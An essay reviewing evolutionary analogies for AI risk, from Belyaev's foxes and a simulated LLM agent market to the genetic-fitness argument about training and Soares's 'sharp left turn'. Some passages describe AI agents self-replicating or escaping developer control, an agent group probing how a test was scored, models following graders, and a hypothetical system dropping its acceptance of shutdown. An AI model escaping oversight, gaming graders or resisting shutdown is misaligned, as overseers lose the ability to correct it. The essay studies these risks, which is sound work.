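The best-known experiment in breeding animals for temperament began in Siberia in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started with 30 male foxes and 100 females, mostly from fur farms. Lyudmila Trut, who later led the project, described it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Staff tested pups every month by offering them food and trying to stroke them. They bred only the tamest foxes, about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. They did not train the foxes, so that any change would be inherited.

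The tamest class of pups whimpered for attention and licked their handlers. These pups made up 18% of the population by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70 to 80% by the late 1990s. A separate line bred for aggression became more aggressive.

Some of the tame foxes also had piebald coats, curled tails or floppy ears. Many biologists took this as evidence of a "domestication syndrome", in which selection for tameness alone produces a set of other traits. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2020) dispute this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced the foxes back to fur farms on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Old photographs show friendly foxes and spotted coats there decades before Belyaev's experiment. Floppy ears were rare even among the tame foxes, with Trut's own figures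 putting them at 0.23%, compared with 0.17% in others.

The critique does not overturn the main result that tameness increased under selection. This result supports Boudry and Friederich's claim that deliberate breeding can make a population less aggressive. But the foxes had a head start, as language models do from pretraining. Belyaev's team could also test tameness directly by putting a hand in the cage, and the foxes had no reason to fake it during the test.

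### A market in which nobody chose the outcome

Selection for one trait can change another, even if selecting animals for tameness does not also give them floppy ears. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with populations of 20 agents. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

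In both markets, each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes were free but each token of output cost one unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable agents. A third, neutral condition had no money, and the program replaced two agents at random in each round.

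| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The payment rules explain both trends. With fines, an agent needed 80% accuracy to break even, and the average agent at the start was losing 215 units per round. With token charges, the average starting agent was losing 209 units per round and would go bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents that wrote less survived longer but got more answers wrong, because the model needs to write out its working. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Their prompts included instructions such as "You are a silent calculator".

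Nobody told the agents how the market worked or whether their answers were right, so they could not have been scheming. The accuracy gain in the neutral condition was not statistically significant, but it may mean that Claude tends to make prompts more thorough whenever it rewrites them. If so, the token market overcame that tendency.

This market counts as domesticated under Boudry and Friederich's test, because the researchers controlled all the copying. Yet it bred agents that were nearly useless at their job, even though no rule rewarded wrong answers. The researchers deliberately chose two traits they knew were linked. Real customers would often notice bad arithmetic, so the result is more worrying for work they can't easily check.

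### Selecting hens by the cage

Breeders can also reward the wrong unit, such as the individual instead of the group. Hens that share a cage often peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers usually trim their beaks to limit the damage. *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an attempt to solve the problem by breeding instead. Starting in 1982, Muir caged White Leghorn hens with others that had the same father, and kept or rejected each family as a whole.

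| Result over one year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Deaths fell between the second and fourth generations. By then, the hens in shared cages were surviving about as well as unselected hens that lived alone. Egg production rose mostly because survival doubled, while the rate of laying among living hens rose by about a third.

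Muir compared group-selected hens with unselected hens, so his experiment does not show what selecting individual birds would have done. A separate test by James Craig and Muir included a commercial line that breeders had developed largely by selecting productive individuals. When 12 hens with untrimmed beaks shared a cage, roughly nine in ten of the commercial hens died, compared with about half of the unselected hens and one in five of the group-selected ones. The commercial line also had different ancestry, so these results are only suggestive evidence about the effect of individual selection.

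The unit of selection affects which traits spread. Suppose nine peaceful hens in a cage would lay 200 eggs each, or 1,800 in total. If one hen is aggressive and takes extra food, she lays 210, but the other eight lay only 195 each, and the total falls to 1,770. A breeder who picks the best individual hens will pick her and spread aggression, while one who picks the best cages will reject hers.

Selecting whole cages works well only if the cages differ genetically, and Muir increased those differences by housing families together. If a cage holds nine randomly chosen hens, the genetic variance between cage averages is 1/9 of the variance between individual hens. If the nine are half-sisters, with a relatedness of 1/4, it is (1 + 8 × 1/4)/9, or 1/3. Grouping hens by family therefore gave Muir three times as much genetic variance between cages as random grouping would have.

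The same arithmetic applies to AI agents that work in teams. A business that copies the agents with the best individual results may spread agents that hoard computing time or take credit for others' work. Copying the best teams instead favours agents that help each other. The starting model also matters. In a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, which Pilgrim and colleagues describe, the top half of the agents in a giving game survived each generation. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those built on GPT-4o. The experiment had no neutral condition, so the way each model wrote new strategies could account for some of the difference.

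Selecting teams does not protect anyone outside the team. Hendrycks notes that chimpanzees cooperate within their troop and attack other troops, and a team of agents selected for joint profit could likewise cooperate to cheat its customers. To protect people, the measure of success has to include what happens to them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reports a related result from a mathematical model in which behaviour that benefits humans puts an AI lineage at a disadvantage in the short run. Selection can still favour some of this behaviour, but mutual benefit is not enough, because targeting must also reach a minimum level of accuracy.

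### What would end domestication

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be extremely dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human supervision, as feral animals do. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish, aggressive creatures, both in computers and in nature. They disagree with Hendrycks about how close AI is to escaping human control over its reproduction.

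Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), call the two conditions the breeder scenario and the ecosystem scenario. For AI to move from the first to the second, several things would have to happen:

- Systems would have to copy themselves and obtain computing power without permission.
- The copies would have to differ in ways that affect their spread and that later copies inherit.
- People would have to be unable to remove unwanted variants as fast as they spread.

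Evolution by natural selection requires variation, so making identical copies is not enough. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or broke into other computers to do so. They say this behavior is not yet a result of evolution but makes the transition to evolution possible. One commenter on Boudry's work thinks the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has already erased the boundary. The AI agents involved did escape their developers' control for a time, but METR's account describes them trying to learn how a test was scored, not a population of copies competing to persist.

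Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding can fail while people are still in charge, because breeders of complex AI can judge only its visible behaviour. If a system does something disastrous once in 50,000 uses, testers who run it 10,000 times have an 82% chance of missing the problem, but with ten million uses a day it would occur about 200 times daily. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders selected dogs by their visible traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This is true, but a dangerous dog can bite only a few people before its owner notices, while a popular model is used all over the world at once.

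Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no evolutionary stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. The GPT-4o episode suggests that this is too strong, because how a model treats its users can affect how long it stays in service and what its successors are like. Boudry and Friederich argue more convincingly that a system that hides selfish aims from its breeders must already be selfish, so hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. But training could produce a motive to hide without any such evolutionary history, as with the schemers in the behavioral selection model.

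AI systems that design their successors are an intermediate case. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that humans will, at least initially, decide which lineages get computing power. Boudry and Friederich argue that even if humans lost that control, the process would not be blind, because an intelligent designer would plan its successors. The process would then depend on the designing system's aims, which is not reassuring if people did not choose them.

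There is more agreement about policy. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. Boudry rejects their appeal to the precautionary principle but supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators cannot act on the difference between breeder and ecosystem conditions until it can be measured. An assessment could start by counting a system's unauthorised copies and checking whether those copies differ.

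### Is AI alive?

In *A New Form Of Life*, the biologist William Haseltine (2026) goes further than any of these writers and argues that AI is already alive. He defines life by four properties: reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy from the environment. He says AI systems have all four and are therefore alive by "any working definition" based on biology.

He responds well to the common objection that AI cannot be alive because it depends on data centres, pointing out that viruses depend on cells and humans depend on the Earth's atmosphere. His comparison with viruses is weaker. Once inside a cell, a virus's genetic material directs the cell to make more copies of the virus. A model's weights normally direct a data centre's computers to produce text, and someone has to decide separately to copy the weights. An agent that copied itself would be more like a virus.

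Human control over copying does not settle whether AI systems are alive either. Seedless bananas are alive, even though they spread because farmers plant cuttings. But if copying by people counts as reproduction, Haseltine's definition of life also covers web browsers, which vary, compete for users and run on electricity.

The claim about "any working definition" is wrong, because a definition NASA has long used requires a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, which excludes software. Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) report in *What Lives?* that no definition is universally accepted. In *Biology don't care* (Pharyngula, 2026), the biologist PZ Myers complained that AI advocates use the concepts of evolutionary biology in a crude and mangled way. He was not writing about Haseltine, but Haseltine's essay does use "reproduce" for very different processes. Even if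 AI counted as alive, we could predict little about its behaviour from that, since moss, lapdogs and the rabies virus all meet Haseltine's definition.

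## Does human evolution show that trained systems will not pursue their training goal?

Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet many people use contraception. Writers on AI often warn that if selection for reproduction produced minds that pursue other things, training may also produce systems with aims their developers never intended. This is probably the best-known argument from evolution in AI safety. It rests on an analogy, so judging it requires some idea of when an analogy counts as evidence.

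### When an analogy counts as evidence

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same relations hold across different sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. The argument therefore depends on whether natural selection relates to human aims as training relates to an AI system's aims. The fact that brains consist of cells while language models run on chips is no objection to it.

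In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life, because they orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses a distinction from John Maynard Keynes to sort the facts in such an argument into known likenesses, known differences and open points, which are things we know about the Earth but not yet about the other planet. The conclusion is always about an open point, in this case whether the other planet has life.

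Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an argument from analogy. "Has the same colour as" and "has the same length as" are logically similar relations, but the fact that swans of the same colour gather in groups doesn't suggest that lines of the same length do. Additional similarities can even mislead. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which makes life on Mars somewhat more plausible. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but early Mars was probably more suitable for life because cold makes life harder.

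The philosopher Mary Hesse required an argument from analogy to have a causal link between the known similarities and the feature being inferred. This is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve properties with electricity in the laboratory, though he knew of no cause linking those properties to the attraction. Paul Bartha's conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, allow other kinds of link. They require a clear connection between the similarities and the inferred feature in the familiar case, and no known difference that would break this connection in the new case.

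For evolution and AI, the connection would have to be causal. Anyone who uses the analogy needs to explain why people do not aim to spread their genes, and then check whether the same cause operates in training. They also need to say whether the analogy is meant to make the conclusion probable or only worth investigating.

### The argument and its versions

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

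1. Natural selection shaped humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not aim at inclusive genetic fitness, as contraception shows.
3. Training resembles natural selection in whatever respect produced this gap.
4. So a trained system may not aim at what its training rewarded.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's early essay *Thou Art Godshatter* illustrates the second premise by contrasting real people with imaginary creatures that care only about genetic fitness. These creatures would have sex only to reproduce, and would eat because they had reasoned that reproduction requires food. Women past childbearing age would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they became a burden.

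Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, turned the comparison into a framework for AI. A trained model may itself search for plans that score well by some goal, and that goal may differ from the one used in training. They compare natural selection to the training procedure and the human brain to a model of this kind. A plant would not count, since it follows ready-made responses instead of searching for plans. In a footnote, they write that they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as a vivid illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof, which shows that something can happen but not how often.

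Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their main example is sugar. Prehistoric people who sought energy-rich food survived more often, but selection gave them a liking for sweetness, not for energy. People later invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. By analogy, a system trained to win people's approval might drug them so that they always expressed approval, once it had enough power to do so. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what our ancestors pursued and what was good for them grew large as technology improved.

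These versions support two conclusions that readers often confuse. The weak conclusion is that a system's aims may differ from its training goal by some unknown amount, and the strong one is that they will by default differ enough to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares base the strong conclusion partly on evolution and partly on the claim that developers will find it very hard to notice and correct such differences. Contraception is not evidence for that claim, which is about AI engineering.

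The comparison remains popular. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calls humans a "famous example" of a learned goal that differs from the training goal.

### Is fitness what natural selection selected for?

The writer Kaj Sotala disputes the first premise in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He argues that natural selection favours particular traits in particular places, and that fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

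He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene variant for paleness, 48 have one pale and one dark copy, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder keeps all 36 of the palest, three quarters of the 48 and half of the 16, which leaves 36, 36 and 8. The pale variant rises from 60% of all copies to 67.5%. If each remaining moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the 120 original pale copies produce 5,400 copies, an average of 45 each, and the 80 original dark copies produce 2,600, an average of 32.5 each.

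Those two numbers are the variants' fitnesses. But the breeder was choosing pale moths, and it would be strange to say he was choosing fit ones. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the choosing.

Selection can also turn against a trait it once favoured. Some bacteria make both a poison and its antidote. Once they have killed every unprotected rival, making the poison wastes energy, so selection favours strains that stop producing it. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears too, after which making the poison is an advantage again. Developers, by contrast, can reward the same thing throughout training, so Sotala thinks the human case may even be weak evidence that AI systems will go on pursuing what their training selected for.

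He also doubts that contraception was much of a break with the past. People limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraceptives. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an asset. On his account, people evolved to weigh children against other things they value, and still do.

A published reply concedes that calling fitness the objective is sloppy, but denies that the argument depends on it. Some human drives, such as the urge to breathe, more or less prescribe the behaviour, while others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, leave the method open. For almost all of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but these old drives eventually led people to invent vaccines, organise an international campaign and wipe out smallpox. Open-ended drives can produce behaviour that selection never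 tested, whether selection had one constant target or many changing ones.

Sotala seems right about the wording, and the reply seems right that better wording saves the weak conclusion. Natural selection favoured a liking for sweetness because sweet food provided energy, and people now pursue sweetness without the energy. That is enough for the analogy, even if natural selection had no single goal. The smallpox example is also hopeful, because at least this human aim carried over well to a new situation. The methods would have astonished people in ancient times, but they would have understood the wish to be rid of a disease.

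### Do people do badly by the standard of fitness?

There are about eight billion people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that human minds failed at reproduction. In the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a writer named Jacob measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes and puts humanity more than 10,000 times above a typical great ape species. He argues that humans have reshaped the world to suit their own aims and still have extremely high fitness, so any mismatch between those aims and fitness must have had a small net effect so far. He adds that individuals who leave no offspring prove little, since in many species only a tiny fraction reproduce.

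His opponent replies that the important question is what people could have done. An animal that leaves no young has usually tried and failed. Many people who could easily raise children choose not to have them, and few men are eager to donate sperm, although donating would spread their genes with little effort. A few people do seem to make spreading their genes a goal, including doctors who committed crimes to father more children, but they are rare enough to be notorious.

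The opponent also discounts the size of the human population as evidence. People developed technology for many reasons, and the power it gave them produced more copies of human DNA for a time, but that power would have helped with almost any aim. A better test of what people want is how they behave once they can get it without reproducing. Replacing a generation takes about 2.1 children per woman, so at an average of 1.5, each generation would be about 29% smaller than the last. Nobody knows how long low birth rates will continue, though, and selection may eventually favour people who want larger families.

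Defenders of the evolutionary argument also reply that most people would refuse some offers that a creature whose real goal was genetic fitness would accept at once. One is an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculation that guides you more reliably to safe places with plenty of food. Another is an offer to kill you and use your atoms to build something that would spread your genes as effectively as possible. Parents who love their children would also go on loving them even if the children no longer had genomes.

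These examples show that people do not aim at fitness, but humanity has still done well by that measure so far, as Jacob's figure shows. This is possible because aims that merely correlate with fitness can promote it for a very long time. An AI system with the wrong aims may likewise be useful for years, so its usefulness would be poor evidence about what it would do with many more options.

### Why people do not aim at fitness

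The third premise is the hardest to assess. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, one speaker asks why anyone would declare AI safety intractable from an armchair on the basis of biological evolution, which "is just not the same thing as ML training". Under Bartha's conditions, whether this difference matters depends on what caused the gap between human aims and fitness, which has at least four plausible causes.

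**Selection acts on behaviour.** Natural selection could favour an aim only through what it led people to do. Hubinger and colleagues express the same limitation in training with two formulas:

*θ*\* = the *θ* that maximises E(*O*_base(*π*_*θ*))

*π*_*θ* = the *π* that maximises E(*O*_mesa(*π* | *θ*))

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *π* is a policy, or way of behaving, *O*_base is the score used in training, *O*_mesa is the model's own goal, and E is an average over situations. The first formula compares weights only by the score of the behaviour they produce, so the model's own goal does not appear in it. The second formula assumes that the model does whatever best serves its own goal.

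One robot vacuum cleaner might have the goal of clean floors, and another the goal of a full dust bag. If each cleans 100 floors in training, they get the same score, so training does not favor the first. In a house with a potted plant, the second may vacuum up the soil to fill its bag.

More information in the training data does not necessarily help. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that reward arrives with the light. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but a model whose goal is to press buttons still gets the same score as one whose goal is to produce light.

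Similarly, before people had reliable contraception, someone who enjoyed sex and cared for the resulting children could leave as many descendants as someone who wanted descendants. This is a real causal similarity between evolution and training.

**Shortcuts take less computation.** A child with no sense of pain, whose only goal was genetic fitness, would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes this calculation unnecessary. In *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, Page (2026) imagines a designer building an agent for a complicated world. The designer cannot list a response to every situation, so the agent has to make decisions for itself. But working out how each possible action affects reproduction would be far too demanding for an animal's brain.

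Training could favour shortcuts for the same reason, especially in complicated tasks, where there are more shortcuts and each saves more work. But the analogy is weaker for language models, because they can often reason at length and developers can state the aim in the instructions instead of leaving the model to infer it.

**Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness.** Early humans could not have learned about DNA from anything they saw or heard. To aim at fitness, they would have needed an inborn model of genes and inheritance, encoded in the genome. Food and pain are much easier for a genome to specify because they are closely connected to what the senses detect. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that evolution seems to differ from machine learning in this respect.

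The difference is much larger for language models than for the systems of 2019. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about honesty, kindness and what developers want from AI. An update can then strengthen behaviour that already draws on those concepts, whereas natural selection had no comparable concept of fitness to strengthen.

One objection is that our ancestors did know about grandchildren. The number of grandchildren would have been a much better guide to fitness than the comfort, curiosity and status that mostly motivate people, yet few people organise their lives around having as many as possible. So the missing concept can't be the whole explanation. Planning decades ahead may have been too difficult, or it may have been hard for genes to attach a desire to a concept that each brain has to learn for itself. The second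 obstacle should be smaller in a neural network, because training directly changes the weights that hold its concepts.

A more common objection is that knowing a goal is different from having it. People have known about natural selection for more than 150 years, but very few have tried to maximise their fitness. A superintelligent system could likewise understand its developers' goal perfectly without sharing it.

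This is correct, but humans learned about fitness long after their basic drives had formed, and only a few generations have passed since. A language model acquires the relevant concepts before it gets rewards. Contraception is good evidence that learning what shaped you need not change what you want, but much weaker evidence about what happens when training rewards an aim the system already understands. Acquiring the concepts early can also do harm, since a model that understands its developers also understands its graders. As training went on, o3 came to follow its grader's supposed preferences more.

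**People gained new options.** A hunter-gatherer who liked sweet food could find fruit and honey, while a modern person can find thousands of products designed to taste good. AI systems may also gain options if they move from answering questions to running companies or laboratories. They would then have better ways of satisfying slightly wrong aims.

Developers can prepare for this in ways that natural selection could not. They can put a system in strange situations before releasing it, look for warning signs in its internal activity, and retrain it. Hunter-gatherers went through no such test of how they would behave in a city. But developers cannot easily test how a system would behave with great power. The system may notice if the power is fake, and testing it with real power is dangerous.

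### Does the human case add anything?

The point about behaviour follows from the fact that most graders see only a model's outputs, so it does not depend on evolution. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem without reference to evolution, as a mismatch between what developers want and the stand-in that a model learns from. The paper proposes treating the problem as one of generalisation.

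The human case probably gives little additional reason to worry to someone who already accepts the general point. It does refute the view that a mind shaped for a goal will automatically adopt that goal, since one counterexample is enough. It cannot show how often the problem will arise, because humans are a single case and the proposed causes only partly match training.

Arguably, humans who cared only about genetic fitness would be a more worrying example than real ones. They would pursue that one goal in every new situation, at the expense of everything else. Real people have many moderate aims, some of which hold up fairly well outside the conditions that produced them.

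Violence is a useful test because natural selection often worked against it. Someone who attacked others at random risked death or exile, although killing must sometimes have been an advantage. High estimates suggest about one killing for every four of our ancestors. Most people today have a strong aversion to murder and would give up a lot to avoid committing one.

The aversion to killing has worrying limits. Strong incentives sometimes override it, and a small minority of people barely have it. It also weakens when the method is unlike any our ancestors knew, so many people would find it easier to order a drone strike than to kill someone with a rock. One participant in a discussion of this example gave the human record about a B−. Another found it only slightly reassuring, since AI systems will not share the situations or senses of early humans.

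The second participant suggested studying language models instead. Researchers know much more about a model's training data than about life in the Stone Age, and they can train another model to test an explanation. To study the aversion to violence, they could train models never to cause harm in one kind of situation and then test them with unfamiliar methods of causing harm. Such experiments would be better evidence about AI than further detail about human birth rates.

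### The comparison with learning in one lifetime

Steven Byrnes, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope have all defended versions of another analogy, which compares training with the learning that a single brain does after birth. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Jacob compares the genome to a short piece of computer code that sets up a network and its learning rule. The brain's learning then corresponds to gradient descent, and evolution corresponds to researchers trying out designs and keeping those that work.

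The human genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. The genome holds about 6 billion bits, while the brain has about 86 trillion connections, or more than 14,000 for every bit. Gradient descent, by contrast, sets every weight in a network.

| | Evolution as training | Lifetime learning as training |
|---|---|---|
| **What corresponds to gradient descent** | Natural selection among genomes | Changes in a brain's connections |
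| **What corresponds to reward** | Reproductive success | Pleasure, pain and other signals in the brain |
| **What contraception illustrates** | A learned goal that differs from the training goal | A reward that differs from the designer's goal |

The two versions of the analogy give different explanations for why people eat sucralose. If evolution corresponds to training, people learned the wrong goal. If lifetime learning corresponds to training, people learned to seek the sweetness their brains rewarded, so the learning worked but the reward was a poor stand-in for nutrition. The remedy for a similar failure in AI would be a better reward.

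During their lifetimes, people evidently learn to care about things in the world that their brains have associated with reward, and not always about the reward itself. Many people refuse heroin although they know how strongly it would activate the brain's reward system, and parents who want their children to be safe would not settle for a pill that made them believe their children were safe. This fits Turner's argument that reward need not become a trained system's goal. But other people do become addicts, so the comparison with human learning does not show whether a trained system will pursue reward.

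Turing's account of his child machine also supports comparing training to lifetime learning, since gradient descent looks more like educating one learner than like choosing between many. But the comparison is inexact, because the brain generates its reward signals using circuits it inherited, while a model's reward usually comes from outside. Language models also start by learning from internet text, which babies don't do.

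Jacob's opponent accepts a comparison between evolution and the way developers test designs and keep some of them, but argues that developers select for impressive results and fix only the faults they notice. This could produce a very powerful system without the values its developers would endorse on reflection. The concern is then how well people can judge what they have built, rather than the mathematics of gradient descent.

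### Where natural selection produced the right motives

Human evolution also had successes. People usually enjoy food when they are hungry, avoid injuries and look after their children, even though genes cannot observe meals or children. An optimist could say that a very simple process produced brains far more intelligent than itself, with motives that mostly served reproduction. People hoping to guide systems more intelligent than themselves face a similar task.

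A 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman shows how this can happen. Artificial creatures lived among food, obstacles and predators. Each had one network that chose its actions and another that rated how good its situation was. The creature's genes fixed the rating network for life, and the creature learned to act in ways that network rated highly. It received no other signal of success, so a creature that inherited high ratings for predators would learn to run towards them. Over many generations, selection favoured creatures that inherited sensible ratings, and these creatures learned useful behaviour quickly.

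Animals seem to have many such ratings instead of one general goal. Hunger, fear and attraction each respond to different signs, and a gazelle that wants to eat grass and avoid a lion acts on whichever drive is stronger. Some biologists think separate drives are safer than a single calculation of fitness, which would be slow and easily distorted by errors or other animals' tricks. Developers might likewise do better with several specific rewards than with one formula for everything they want, although each added reward is another they could get wrong.

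This offers only limited comfort, for two reasons. First, the animals alive today descend from those whose motives worked, so we do not see the many lineages that died out. Evolution continued despite those failures, but developers of a very powerful system could not risk similar ones. Second, the success is measured by fitness, which people have little reason to value. If AI systems served human values only as well as people serve fitness, the result might include much that we value very little.

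Jacob thinks having many AI systems would provide some protection, since a large population can serve a goal well even if most individuals serve it badly. He accepts that this would not help if the first sufficiently capable system suddenly took over. He compares that to a medieval person conquering the world by magic, and gives a 50 to 90% probability that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by the standard of human fitness. These figures are guesses, but even this optimist's estimate leaves a large chance of failure.

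### What the likenesses and differences permit

The comparison supports the weak conclusion fairly well, mainly because training and natural selection both act on behaviour. It does little to support the strong conclusion, because the known differences affect how large the gap is likely to be and whether anyone can correct it.

| Point of comparison | Natural selection and people | Training and AI systems | What one may infer |
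|---|---|---|---|
| **Likeness:** selection by results | Aims spread only through their effects on behaviour | Most graders score only outputs | Good performance does not establish that a system has the intended aim |
| **Partial likeness:** shortcuts | Pain and hunger save calculation | Simple aims may save computation, but models can reason at length | Complicated tasks may favour aims that merely accompany reward |
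| **Likely likeness:** new options | Technology separated sweetness from energy | Systems may gain powers they lacked in training | Aims that agree in training can later come apart |
| **Difference:** available concepts | Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness | Language models have concepts of their developers' aims and of graders | Human evolution says little about rewarding an aim that a system already understands |
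| **Difference:** what changes | Genes, which shape brains indirectly | Weights, which training adjusts directly | Difficulties caused by the genome need not recur in training |
| **Difference:** correction | Nobody inspected human aims or planned ahead | Developers can test, inspect and retrain | Developers may correct some gaps, but only those they can detect |
| **Open point:** size of the gap | People care about children but not about genes as such | Unknown, and probably different for each system | The human case does not supply a probability of catastrophe |

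## Does the rise of human culture predict a sudden jump in AI ability?

Human abilities grew enormously in a period too short for much genetic change, and human aims did not move towards genetic fitness. In 2022, Nate Soares predicted that AI would go through something similar, which he called the "sharp left turn". He argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that a system will at some point start to work well in fields far beyond its training, such as bioengineering, while the good behaviour it learned in training fails to carry over.

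### A claim about speed and a claim about behaviour

Soares expects one system to master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, without specific training for its most impressive feats. Humans reached the moon without being bred for rocket engineering. The record for life on Earth on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity rises sharply when humans appear. An AI that improves its own design could cause a similar jump, but the argument doesn't depend on self-improvement, since humans surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

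The claim about behaviour rests on a difference between skills and goals. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making effective plans, because the same logic applies in each case. Those lessons are useful for almost any goal, so they don't push a system towards the goals its developers prefer. Soares imagines a company that trains AI systems in video games to let operators remove them, leave the landscape intact and answer moral questions well. This works until a system becomes much more capable, realises that shutdown would stop it from achieving its goals, and drops the habits that made it accept shutdown.

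A later essay, *Sharp Left Turn*, criticises the many readers who reduce Soares's argument to the observation that abilities generalise better than good behaviour. Soares was making a claim about what would cause this difference.

A sudden jump in ability and worsening behaviour could each happen without the other. Ability might jump while a system's aims remain as intended, or it might rise gradually while behaviour gets worse and developers have years to notice. The two together are the most dangerous case, because a jump leaves little time to correct bad behaviour. The genetic-fitness argument is about behaviour, so whether human history also supports the claim about speed depends on what caused the jump in human ability.

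### Pope's explanation of the human jump

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) starts from the observation that nearly everything an animal learns in its life is lost when it dies. Its genes reach the next generation, but selection changes them slowly. The same was true of humans until culture let them pass on some of what they knew.

He estimates that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, about 120,000 adjustments survive per generation.

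A simpler calculation shows the effect of passing on knowledge. Suppose each generation discovers 100 useful things and inherits a fixed share of what the previous generation knew.

| Share passed on | Known by the 100th generation | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 111 | 111 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 6,340 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 10,000 | None |

No generation here is cleverer than any other. The whole difference comes from how much survives each death.

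Training a neural network resembles the bottom row, because each update starts from the weights that earlier updates produced. Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but Pope points out that each leading model uses far more computation than the last. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11% of what the new one uses. Recovering all of that earlier computation would therefore help only a little.

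To reproduce the human situation, developers would need to give an inner learning process about a billion times more computation than the outer process that designs it, then let it run unsupervised. Researchers have tried much milder versions. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computation for the inner learning as for the outer process, and later work performed about as well with almost no inner learning.

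Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the human jump, and AI development lacks that cause, evolution gives no reason to expect a jump in AI. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers may have to worry about their fuel tanks, but they can't learn anything about that risk from those explosions.

He accepts that AI progress could still speed up suddenly for other reasons. AI systems might contribute more to AI research than people do, or gather their own training data, for example by running biology experiments. He expects either route to produce a smaller jump than culture did, because there is no billionfold surplus of wasted learning to put to use, and he thinks developers can experiment with both in advance.

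Pope also disputes the claim about behaviour. He compares training to lifetime learning, so he sees a modern person as a second training run on different data. On this view, modern people's behaviour is little evidence of how one trained model will handle unfamiliar inputs. He lists eight methods for shaping or checking AI behaviour and eleven advances in ability, and expects none of the 88 pairings to clash catastrophically. Researchers can test this by checking whether the advance in a given pair makes the method less effective. He is more worried about systems that refine their own training data, because a model's values depend much more on its data than on its architecture.

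### Did animals really lose what they learned?

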